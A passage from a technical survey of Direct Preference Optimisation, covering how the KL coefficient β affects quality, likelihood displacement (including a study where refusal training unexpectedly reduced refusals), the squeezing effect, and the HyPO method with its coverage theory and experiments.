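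The reason quality falls is less clear, because KL rose almost steadily through the Pythia runs, and anything else that builds up during training would also correlate with the decline. The KL of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so it can rise because summaries get longer, even if each token departs no further from the reference. The runs did not measure whether the worse summaries were unlike those in the preference data. Showing that out-of-distribution responses cause the decline would require comparing policies at the same KL whose outputs differ in how well the data cover them.

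*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that DPO overfits because it never scores responses found by exploration. The Pythia results are evidence against overfitting in the sense of memorising the pairs, because the decline began before any model had seen a pair twice. But a model can also overfit by learning a real but shallow regularity, such as a preference for longer summaries, and applying it too widely. The resulting summaries would be bad but not especially unusual.

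Rafailov and colleagues favour the out-of-distribution explanation, and in an appendix they suggest a mechanism for it. If each token is treated as an action, a trained policy implies a value for every partial answer:

V = β log Σ π_ref(t) exp(v(t)/β).

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t, and v(t) is the reward for choosing t plus the value of the longer answer that results. This is a soft maximum. With two equally likely tokens worth 1 and 0, V is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. A small β therefore lets one overrated token inflate the value of everything that leads to it, even if the token never occurs in the data. Offline reinforcement learning often fails this way, and researchers in that field call the problem out-of-distribution bootstrapping. The idea is hard to apply to DPO because the formula holds for any policy, good or bad, and no step of DPO estimates these values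 from one another. The mechanism would explain why a small β makes over-optimisation worse, but the Pythia runs do not test it.

Nguyen and colleagues come closer to a test, because their method, IS-DPO, changes the weighting of the data. It multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio π/π_ref for both of its responses, up to a cap, so pairs that the current policy would no longer produce count for less. At β = 0.01, IS-DPO kept the KL much lower than most other methods did, and its win rate did not decline. At β = 0.1, it reached a higher KL than the other methods and still had a better win rate, which is difficult to explain if distance from the reference itself lowers quality.

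Even so, the weights shrank as training went on, so the model learned from fewer pairs. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping. The benefit could come from a better match between data and policy or just from less training.

### Choosing β

On the left side of the hump, a policy is too close to the reference to have gained much. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) found in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* that the usual β of 0.1 often leaves a model there. They trained two 7B models on UltraFeedback for up to three epochs at five values of β. The table gives the models' length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores and the share of held-out pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

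| β | Mistral 7B, score | Mistral 7B, accuracy | Tulu 2 7B, score | Tulu 2 7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | – | 8.50 | – |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 9.38 | 77.3% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4% | 9.96 | 77.8% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 10.46 | 76.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 7.86 | 75.8% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | degenerate | 75.0% |

Relaxing the penalty helped both models up to a point. The best β was 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu, and halving it again lowered each model's score by more than the whole gain over β = 0.1. The implicit reward's accuracy hardly reflected this decline. At β = 0.005, Tulu's output was degenerate, but its implicit reward still ranked three quarters of the pairs correctly. Mistral's accuracy was highest at the β where its score fell. However, Liu and colleagues picked each run's checkpoint by validation loss, which the Qwen3 results suggest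 is a poor guide.

They traced the instability partly to individual tokens. At small β, a few tokens had probabilities thousands of times lower than under the reference model, and the token that ends a response lost the most on average. The best Mistral model wrote answers about 75% longer than before DPO. A penalty on whole sequences allows such large drops in probability, because a large change in a few tokens can be a small part of the total penalty.

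The best β also depends on the reference policy. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with the stronger Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as its reference, the best β rose to 1 and the score to 20.25, close to the reference's own 20.55. Staying near that reference improved the model. But a stronger reference does not always help. With Llama 3 70B as the reference, which scored 34.40 on its own, Mistral reached only 15.37, at a β of 0.01. Liu and colleagues suspect that the two models were too dissimilar.

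All of this treats β as a dial for KL, which is only partly true. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β also multiplies the gradient. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to h has size βσ(−βh), which is β/2 at the start of training. Suppose that training effectively stops when this slope falls below some tolerance τ. The final margin is then

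h = log(β/τ − 1)/β for β above 2τ.

At lower values of β the model barely changes during training, and the margin is greatest at a β of about 4.6τ. In a sweep on Qwen3 4B with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, the final KL per token was 0.54 at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at still smaller β the model hardly changed. Optimisers that rescale the gradient hide much of this effect. The Pythia runs used one of these, RMSProp, which may be why their β and KL were so neatly related.

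The same entanglement makes losses misleading. Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL from the reference differed by a factor of about three and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates by about 14 percentage points. Dividing the DPO loss by β removes the factor of β that scales the gradient, without changing the optimum.

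A β that worked in one paper is therefore weak evidence of what will work in another. In the Qwen3 experiment of Mahadik and colleagues, the best and worst settings for the 4B model were about 295 Elo points apart, so a model trained with the best settings would win roughly 84% of comparisons against one trained with the worst. The worst settings left the model worse than it started. Settings that worked well for one model size or dataset did not reliably work well for another.

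### A separate β for each pair

If the best β varies so much between models, it may also vary between examples. Lee and colleagues developed ε-DPO, which chooses a β for each preference pair during training. It estimates how strongly the policy would favour the preferred response if β were slightly lower or higher. Training extra models to find out would take far too much compute, so ε-DPO approximates them by moving the current model's token scores further from the reference model's or back towards them. It lowers β for a pair when a lower β would separate the two responses better, and raises β when a higher one would. If there is no consistent trend, it leaves β unchanged. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

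On Llama 3 8B Instruct, ε-DPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (46.4% against 40.3%) and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts (36.7% against 32.6%). On Mistral, the gain was large on AlpacaEval 2 (35.6% against 26.8%) but under one point on Arena-Hard. MT-Bench scores hardly differed between the two methods on either model. The scores for DPO and most other methods came from earlier papers, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

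Lee and colleagues also compared win rates at different levels of KL divergence, using Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data with β from 0.01 to 0.5. The best ε-DPO model had a higher win rate than the best DPO model. TR-DPO, which relaxes the penalty by regularly moving the reference policy towards the current one, moved further from the original reference and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL. Both the method of relaxing the penalty and the amount of relaxation seem to matter.

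It is less clear that better control of KL produces the gain. Raising β for one pair also increases that pair's share of the gradient, and an optimiser that rescales the total gradient can't undo this. Lee and colleagues found that ε-DPO tends to raise β on pairs where the model is unsure which response is better, so those pairs get more weight in training. An earlier method, β-DPO, does the opposite and raises β where the implicit rewards are far apart. It scored 43.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with the same Llama model. Both methods scored higher than plain DPO, so the results don't yet show which pairs need the stronger penalty.

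## Training runs in which the preferred answer loses probability

Many policies have the same loss on a set of preference pairs, so the one a model ends up with depends on the path gradient descent takes. On that path, the preferred answer often becomes less likely, along with the rejected one, while the loss keeps falling. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

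### The gradient on one pair

The DPO loss for a pair is log(1 + e^(−βh)), where h is again the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected answer. The reference probabilities inside h are constants, so they drop out when we differentiate h with respect to the network's weights:

∇loss = −β σ(−βh) [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)].

A training step moves against this gradient, so it adds the gradient of log π(y_w|x) and subtracts the gradient of log π(y_l|x), with equal weight. The reference policy and β affect only the factor in front, so on a single pair they change the size of the step but not its direction.

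Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, argue that once a pair has a positive margin, a larger β makes the updates smaller and so tends to pull the policy back towards the reference. The formula only partly supports this. A larger β shrinks the factor only when βh is above about 1.28, where the policy predicts the label with more than about 78% confidence. The factor is also positive at every margin, so as long as a pair's labels agree, DPO may push its margin up more weakly but never pulls it back.

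When training on a single pair, the preferred answer can lose probability only if several answers share parameters. Suppose instead that each answer has its own adjustable score z, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A gradient step that raises log π(y) then changes the score of y in proportion to 1 − π(y), and the score of every other answer j in proportion to −π(j). The π(j) terms cancel when the rejected answer's gradient is subtracted from the preferred answer's. The preferred answer's score therefore rises, the rejected answer's score falls by the same amount, and all other scores stay the same, so the preferred answer must gain probability.

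### How a third answer can gain the most

A language model computes each token's score as a dot product between a hidden vector c, which depends on the text so far, and an output vector a(y) for that token (its unembedding). Treat the three city names as single tokens and give them made-up output vectors with two coordinates, one for "Australian" and one for "capital":

- "Canberra" is (1, 1).
- "Sydney" is (1, 0).
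- "Vienna" is (0, 3), because the model associates it with being a capital more strongly than it does Canberra.

If c starts at (3.2, 0), "Canberra" and "Sydney" again have probabilities of 49% each, and "Vienna" has 2%. We then train the model to prefer "Canberra" over "Sydney", adjusting only c. The gradient of h with respect to c is a(Canberra) − a(Sydney) = (0, 1). The "Australian" coordinate cancels because both answers have it, so each step increases only the "capital" coordinate of c. When that coordinate reaches t, the score for "Canberra" has risen by t and the score for "Vienna" by 3t, while the score for "Sydney" is unchanged.

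| | Start | "Canberra" at its peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of "Canberra" to "Sydney" | 1 | 2.3 | 9 |
| Probability of "Canberra" | 49.0% | 60.6% | 22.6% |
| Probability of "Sydney" | 49.0% | 26.3% | 2.5% |
| Probability of "Vienna" | 2.0% | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.652 | 0.589 |

The loss in the last column is the same as for policies A and B, and gradient descent has produced a policy much closer to B. In general, a small step changes log π(y_w) in proportion to (a(y_w) − ā) · (a(y_w) − a(y_l)), where ā is the average output vector weighted by the current probabilities. The preferred answer loses probability when its score rises more slowly than the average score.

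Training follows the same path at every β, which only determines how fast and how far it goes. IPO also follows this path but stops when h reaches 1/(2β). With β above 0.6, it would stop before the probability of "Canberra" began to fall, and with β at 0.1, it would continue until "Vienna" had over 99% of the probability. Real training also adjusts the output vectors, which raises the preferred answer's score and works against displacement.

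### Tests with one prompt and one token

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long answers, interference between training examples or the supervised fine-tuning stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these possible causes in one experiment. They used prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned three models to reply with one token, and then ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

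| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" as well as a variant of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah" as well as variants of "no" |
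| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "No", "Never" and "Maybe" as well as variants of "sure" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred one, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens that meant the opposite of both. The results were similar with IPO and with base models without supervised fine-tuning.

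The paper's theory matches the city example. For single tokens, displacement is worse when the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens point in similar directions, and when other likely tokens align with the difference between those vectors. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, which largely cancels in the difference, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

For longer answers, the hidden vectors matter too. Razin and colleagues condense this into a score they call CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let S_w be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over all positions of the preferred answer, and S_l the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

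CHES = S_w · S_l − |S_w|².

A high CHES score means the model represents the two answers similarly. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as freely trainable and sets a group of coefficients to one because they are mostly positive in practice, so the score needed an empirical test. The researchers sorted pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm by CHES score, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles and trained on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, preferred answers lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in subsets with low scores. Neither the number of edits separating the two texts nor the similarity of their final hidden vectors predicted displacement.

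CHES partly measures the lengths of the two answers, because nearly all the dot products between hidden vectors are positive. A pair with a long rejected answer and a short preferred one therefore tends to score high whatever the texts mean.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same researchers looked for catastrophic displacement in a realistic task. They had Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each write two answers per unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other answers, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. Although the pairs favoured refusals, DPO training on them lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

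Both models already refused most of the prompts, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. Such a pair shows which refusal the reward model scored higher, but not whether to refuse, much like a pair that prefers "No" to "Never". During training, probability moved from refusals to compliance.

Razin and colleagues tested data filtering by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES. The refusal rate rose more than it did when they kept all the pairs and added a supervised loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell when they kept more than that. A likely reason for the rise is that low-CHES pairs tend to contain one refusal and one harmful answer, so the model learns the distinction that the training was meant to teach. Training on so few pairs would also limit any kind of drift, but that would not by itself make a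 model refuse more.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland studied the effect of pushing down the rejected answer on its own. A gradient step of size η against one token lowers its score by η(1 − π), where π is that token's probability, and raises the score of every other token j by ηπ(j). The most likely token's score therefore rises the most. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, a step of size 1 against the last one changes them to 89%, 8.7%, 2.1% and 0.2%. The top token gains about nine percentage points, of which less than one comes from the rejected token and the rest from the two middle tokens. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and show that it is worse when the rejected token is already unlikely.

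In DPO, an equal push towards the preferred answer cancels the ηπ(j) terms, as shown earlier, but only where both answers have the same preceding text. After the first token where the answers differ, the two pushes act on different distributions and no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the combined effect is more complicated than the effect of the negative push they analyse.

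Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of different responses in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs. The preferred answers, the rejected ones and ChatGPT's paraphrases of both all lost probability. To find out what gained probability, they recorded the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred answer. The average log-probability of the resulting strings rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. A log-probability of −63 is still only about 4 in 10²⁸, so the missing probability did not go to these strings as complete answers. The rise shows that the model's next-token distributions became more peaked, which Ren and Sutherland suggest may explain why some preference-trained models repeat phrases.

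Later work has tried to identify which part of the push against rejected answers makes the preferred answer lose probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes the loss to "easy negatives", whose gradient the factor σ(−βh) often fails to suppress. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to errors that grow along directions in which the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimiser that penalises curvature.

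### Pairs from the model and pairs from elsewhere

If squeezing is worst when the rejected response is unlikely, training on the model's own responses should reduce it. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *3D-Properties*, using a toy problem with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in a preference pair. The preferred responses gained probability at first and later lost it to the unseen ones. This shift was mild when the preferred and rejected responses both started out fairly likely, as they would if the model had generated them.

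The comparison was repeated on mathematics problems with two Baichuan2 models. The preferred answers from outside the model were the dataset's own solutions, and the rejected ones came from Qwen1.5 7B. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the trained model's solution full marks.

| Source of preferred answers | Source of rejected answers | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 32.2% | 44.5% |
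| The model itself | The model itself | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside | The model itself | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| The model itself | Outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Training on the model's own pairs gave the best results at both sizes, and it lowered the probability of rejected answers most slowly. The squeezing account fits the 13B results well, since both settings with outside rejected answers left the model worse than before training, but it does not fit the 33B results well, because pairs entirely from outside gave the second-best results there.

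Yan and colleagues explain the collapse by differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities. The derivative for the rejected answer is π(y_w)/π(y_l) times as large as the one for the preferred answer, so it grows without bound as π(y_l) approaches zero. But training adjusts the network's scores, and changing the score of a very unlikely answer barely changes its probability. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives are always equal in size, and both shrink as the margin between the answers grows. The unbounded growth therefore comes mostly from differentiating with respect to probabilities. The same objection applies to their claim that reward models avoid the imbalance, because the DPO loss is just as balanced when differentiated with respect to the implicit rewards.

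The refusal experiment also shows that a model's own answers can be the wrong data. Refusal rates collapsed when the models were trained on pairs of their own answers. When Razin and colleagues instead used human-labelled answers written by a range of other models, the preferred answers gained probability and refusal rates did not collapse. In that case, how clearly the two answers in a pair differed mattered more than which model wrote them.

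### The forward-KL reply

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) argue that a falling probability for preferred answers need not be a problem. Engineers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers first. Lambert shows that this fine-tuning minimises the forward KL from the data distribution to the model, so if it succeeds, the preferred answers look like the reference policy's own samples. The mean implicit reward on such samples is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), as derived earlier, so it must be negative once the policy moves away from the reference.

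They checked this by plotting win rates from the Pythia summarisation runs against the square root of this estimated forward KL. Win rates rose at first and then fell, so the models wrote better summaries with a moderate loss of probability on the preferred ones. They conclude that this loss is not necessarily harmful and can even be necessary for improvement.

The argument explains why the average falls, but it applies equally to good and bad policies, such as the two in the Canberra and Sydney example. The forward and reverse KL also tend to grow together during training, so the plot adds little to the earlier finding that win rates peak at a moderate reverse KL. Finally, the average has to fall only to the extent that the reference already matches the preferred answers, and in the low-CHES subsets, preferred answers gained probability.

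Whether displacement does harm depends on which answers gain probability, and the probability of the labelled text is a poor guide to that. A long answer with a log-probability of −130 will practically never appear word for word, so a drop to −150 has no direct effect on what users see. The model refuses as often as before if the probability moves to other wordings of the same refusal, but less often if it moves to compliance, even though the labelled refusals may have lost the same amount in both cases. Telling these cases apart requires sampling from the trained model and classifying the answers. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success in general instruction-following that displacement is often benign there, but they could demonstrate the harm in refusal training because its answers are easy to classify as refusals or compliance.

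### Weakening the push against the rejected answer

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces π(y_l|x) in the loss with a mixture:

π_mix(y_l|x) = λ π(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y_l|x), with λ between 0 and 1.

Once the rejected answer is much less likely than under the reference, lowering its probability further hardly changes the mixture, so the downward push fades while the upward push on the preferred answer continues. The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x), so if the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the preferred answer keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability. This is guaranteed only when training on a single pair, because with many pairs the loss on one can rise while the average falls.

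This loss distinguishes the two policies, which had the same DPO loss. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, policy A, which mostly answers "Canberra", has a loss of 0.640, and policy B, which mostly answers "Vienna", has a loss of 0.746. The reference policy's loss is 0.693, so moving from it to policy B would now increase the loss.

The measured gains are smaller. The table shows total scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DPOP is an earlier method that penalises the policy when it gives the preferred answer a lower probability than the reference model does.

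| | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, and IFEval has 541 prompts, so an IFEval score has a standard error of roughly two points. Bounded-DPO came first in all three columns, which is encouraging, but no single difference on IFEval is convincing. The evidence on displacement is clearer. In a run of 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the probabilities of both answers, while Bounded-DPO raised the probability of the preferred one and stayed much closer to the reference model.

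Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on both answers of each pair before DPO, so that DPO no longer lowers the probability of text that is already unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model lost slightly more often than it won against a conventionally fine-tuned one. After both models had four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude 3. Two epochs later, its win rates had fallen to 67% and 54%.

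The complete regulariser from *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, described earlier, would also penalise a joint fall of both labelled answers.

Weakening the push against rejected answers helps only up to a point. Yan and colleagues gave the rejected term its own, smaller β. In a poem-writing test with the preferred term's β at 0.1, lowering the rejected term's β below about 0.08 brought no consistent improvement. They suspect that the method then starts to behave like supervised fine-tuning. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) gives a possible reason for this limit. It finds that this push has no clear effect on the outcome on familiar data, but that late in training it does affect the outcome on out-of-distribution data, where it may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

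## Adding a KL penalty measured on the model's own samples

Weakening the push against rejected answers changes how DPO treats the labelled text, but training still doesn't measure how far the model's own output has moved from the reference model's. Measuring this with the reverse KL requires samples from the model, because the reverse KL is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the model generates.

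Averaging the same log-ratio over a fixed dataset gives a different quantity. In the earlier example, policy A mostly answers "Canberra" and policy B mostly answers "Vienna". If the preference data contain "Canberra" and "Sydney" once each, the mean log-ratio over the dataset is −0.51 for policy A and −2.79 for policy B, while the true reverse KLs are 0.36 and 3.23. The dataset average is negative for both policies and lower for policy B, which has moved further from the reference policy, because the dataset doesn't include "Vienna", where policy B has put most of its probability. If the dataset consisted of many samples from the reference policy, the average would approach the negative of the forward KL.

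The DPO loss contains a weak pull towards the reference policy, the squared term β²h²/8 in its expansion for small h. If both responses in a pair are independent samples from the reference policy, the mean of h²/2 is the variance of the log-ratio across such samples. The term therefore penalises changing the probabilities of these responses by different factors. Scaling all their probabilities down by the same factor leaves the variance unchanged, so the term does not penalise a move from policy A to policy B.

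Nguyen and colleagues show the same thing through the gradient, which has two parts. The first acts only on samples from the reference policy, and the second lowers the probability of all those samples together, more strongly as the forward KL grows. If the responses come from the current policy instead, the second part vanishes, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1 and so the average of ∇log π over its own samples is always zero. The first part is then proportional to the gradient of the reverse KL, which explains the match described earlier.

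### The HyPO algorithm

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proposed hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds the missing measurement to DPO. It minimises the DPO loss plus λ KL(π ‖ π_ref), where λ is a separate coefficient. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pairs and compute the DPO loss on them.
2. Take prompts from the dataset and have the current policy write new responses to them, two per prompt in the experiments.
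3. For each new response, compute the log-ratio between policy and reference, treat it as a constant, and multiply it by the gradient of log π(y|x). The average estimates the gradient of the reverse KL.
4. Update the model with the gradient from step 1 plus λ times the gradient from step 3.

To reduce noise, step 3 takes each response's log-ratio and subtracts that of the other response to the same prompt. The update then lowers the probability of the response with the larger log-ratio. Unlike online DPO, HyPO does not use labels or reward model scores for the new responses.

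In the city example, the KL penalty breaks the tie between policies with the same DPO loss. Among policies that favour "Canberra" over "Sydney" by 9 to 1, the reverse KL is lowest when "Vienna" has a probability of 2.9%. That policy therefore has a lower total loss than policy B for any positive λ. If training started to move probability to "Vienna", that answer would appear more often in the samples, so the KL estimate would reflect the shift.

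The summarisation experiments used a coefficient of 0.0001, which is small but not negligible next to DPO's own gradient weights. At β = 0.05, DPO multiplies the gradient of each log-probability by 0.025 at the start of training, and by less once the margin is positive. The KL term would give a sampled summary with a log-ratio of 45 a weight of 0.0045, or 18% of DPO's starting weight, before the subtraction in step 3.

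### Two coverage conditions

Song and colleagues derived HyPO from an analysis of coverage, which is how well the responses in the preference data represent those another policy π would generate. They assume the data come from the reference policy π_ref, and they measure coverage by the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses.

Global coverage requires this ratio to stay below some constant C_glo for every possible policy. KL-ball coverage requires a bound only for policies whose reverse KL from the reference is at most ε. Its constant, C_ε, depends on ε and is never larger than C_glo. In the city example, a policy that always answers "Vienna" has a ratio of 1/0.02, so C_glo is 50. If the reverse KL is limited to 0.36, the probability of "Vienna" can rise to at most about 22%, and the ratio is at most about 11. Policy A also has a reverse KL of 0.36, but it raises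 the probability of "Canberra" to 88%.

Now suppose that the learned reward, implicit or explicit, has a mean squared error of δ on responses from the reference policy. The theorems compare policies by the KL-penalised objective computed with the true reward:

- With global coverage, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times C_glo √δ.
- Without global coverage, some policies that meet DPO's error condition have an objective of minus infinity, however small δ is. The same holds for IPO under a similar condition.
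- RLHF falls short by at most a constant times C_ε √δ, with ε = 2R′/β, provided that the reward model's scores always lie between −R′ and R′.

The negative result uses three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the reference policy can produce only the first two. The implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both set √δ below their true values, so the mean squared error is exactly δ. This multiplies their probabilities by exp(−√δ/β) relative to the best policy, and the probability they lose must go to y₃. At β = 0.1, a reward error of 0.1 moves 63% of the probability to y₃. The reference policy gives y₃ no probability, so the reverse KL is infinite.

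This counterexample is stronger than Xu and colleagues', which needed a deterministic preference and allowed arbitrarily large reward errors. But both require a reference probability of exactly zero. If the reference probability is one in a billion instead, the same 63% shift is still possible and adds almost nothing to δ, but its KL penalty is finite.

The proofs of the positive results use a change of measure. Each learned policy is optimal for its own learned reward, so its shortfall under the true reward is at most the difference between the average reward error on the best policy's responses and the average on its own. The proof bounds this difference by a root-mean-square error, then replaces both policies with the reference policy, under which δ limits the error, and this replacement introduces the factor C.

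Covering the KL ball is enough for RLHF, because bounded scores keep the optimal policy inside it. At the optimum, log(π/π_ref) equals r̂/β − log Z, and log Z is at least the average of r̂/β over the reference policy's samples. The reverse KL is therefore at most the average of r̂/β over π's samples minus its average over the reference policy's samples. If r̂ lies between −R′ and R′, this difference is at most 2R′/β. For scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats.

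Much of the separation comes from assuming that reward scores are bounded. Song and colleagues accept that a reward model with unbounded scores could fail on y₃ in the same way, but defend the assumption because engineers routinely clip or normalise rewards. Bounded scores also limit the ratio π/π_ref to exp(2R′/β), without any assumption about coverage. DPO's implicit reward has no built-in bound. HyPO supplies one by limiting the reverse KL, and a version with a hard limit of 2R′/β has the same guarantee as RLHF. Because R′ is unknown, the practical algorithm uses a penalty instead, which leaves λ to be tuned.

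### How much error fits inside a KL ball

The guarantee is useful only if C_ε is reasonably small, and Song and colleagues warn that it may not be. Even when the KL divergence is at most ε, a single response can have a ratio as large as exp(ε/π(y|x)), because KL uses only the logarithm of the ratio and weights it by the response's probability.

With a budget of 1 nat, for instance, a policy can give 10% of its probability to an answer that the reference policy produces about once in 220,000 samples, which makes the answer about 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference. If the reward model overrates this answer by 10 points, the error adds only about 0.0005 to the mean squared error on reference samples, but it inflates the average reward on the policy's own samples by 1 point. The reward can therefore be inaccurate on the responses the policy now produces even when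 the KL is small, so even an exactly enforced penalty can fail.

Song and colleagues cite earlier work showing that explicit pessimism, which values poorly covered responses at the low end of what the data allow, only requires the data to cover the best policy. But this method takes too much computation to use on language models. They conjecture, but do not prove, that RLHF with a KL penalty can't match the guarantee of explicit pessimism, because KL is too weak to produce pessimism.

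### Unseen answers that deserve to gain probability

A KL penalty also restrains useful changes. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose two features have values (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a reward that is linear in those features. With weights of 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make the first response best and contradict its conclusion.) Preferences between the first two responses are enough to learn that the second feature is more valuable. From a uniform reference, the optimal policy raises the probability of the third response, which never appeared in the data, and lowers the probability of both labelled responses.

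A simulation with 100 responses and 16 features showed the same pattern. The labels covered 50 of the responses, but not the best one. Under both DPO and reinforcement learning, the best response gained probability while preferred responses lost it. The reverse KL ignores quality, so it penalises a shift towards a better response as much as a shift to "Vienna".

In a second simulation, the 500 responses shared no features, and the average probability of unseen responses still rose under DPO. This is surprising because, as shown earlier, a DPO step doesn't change the scores of unseen responses when each response has its own score. If the policy starts out uniform, the unseen responses must then lose probability overall. The rise may have come from the choice of optimiser or starting policy.

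### What HyPO changed in practice

The main test compared DPO and HyPO on the TL;DR summarisation data. Both methods trained Pythia models for one epoch with β = 0.05. GPT-4 judged the summaries of 600 posts. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | DPO, 1.4B | HyPO, 1.4B | DPO, 2.8B | HyPO, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 win rate | 42.2% (2.5) | 46.4% (2.4) | 44.4% (0.4) | 50.5% (1.9) |
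| Reward-model score | 0.16 (0.05) | 0.37 (0.05) | 2.43 (0.10) | 2.51 (0.13) |
| Reverse KL from the reference | 44.9 (1.3) | 27.1 (2.3) | 69.0 (3.1) | 49.0 (4.2) |

HyPO lowered the reverse KL by 40% for the 1.4B model and 29% for the 2.8B model. The new samples had no labels, so only the KL term can explain the difference. The gain in win rate is convincing for the 2.8B model but only about twice its standard error for the 1.4B model. A trained reward model scored the two 2.8B models almost equally.

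The experiment doesn't show whether HyPO improves the trade-off between KL and quality or just stops the model at a better point on the same curve. DPO's win rate in the earlier Pythia runs peaked at a moderate KL and then fell, so anything that reduced drift from the reference might have helped, including a larger β or an earlier checkpoint. A comparison at equal KL would distinguish the two explanations. Song and colleagues also trained both methods for five epochs and found that HyPO stayed closer to the reference, which they describe as mitigating overfitting. But they report only the KL for those runs, so it is unclear how good the summaries were.

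The general chat experiments compared HyPO with DPO by training the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. HyPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, against 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% before training. The MT-Bench score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO and to 8.09 with HyPO. The HyPO runs also penalised the length of the sampled responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL term.

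With sampling, the summarisation runs took four to five hours instead of one to two, and the chat runs took 18 hours instead of three. HyPO still avoids the reward model and value network that PPO needs, though its summaries won less often than PPO's. Song and colleagues take the lower win rate as a sign that coverage doesn't fully explain PPO's advantage, and suggest a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one.

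### Varying the KL coefficient in reinforcement learning

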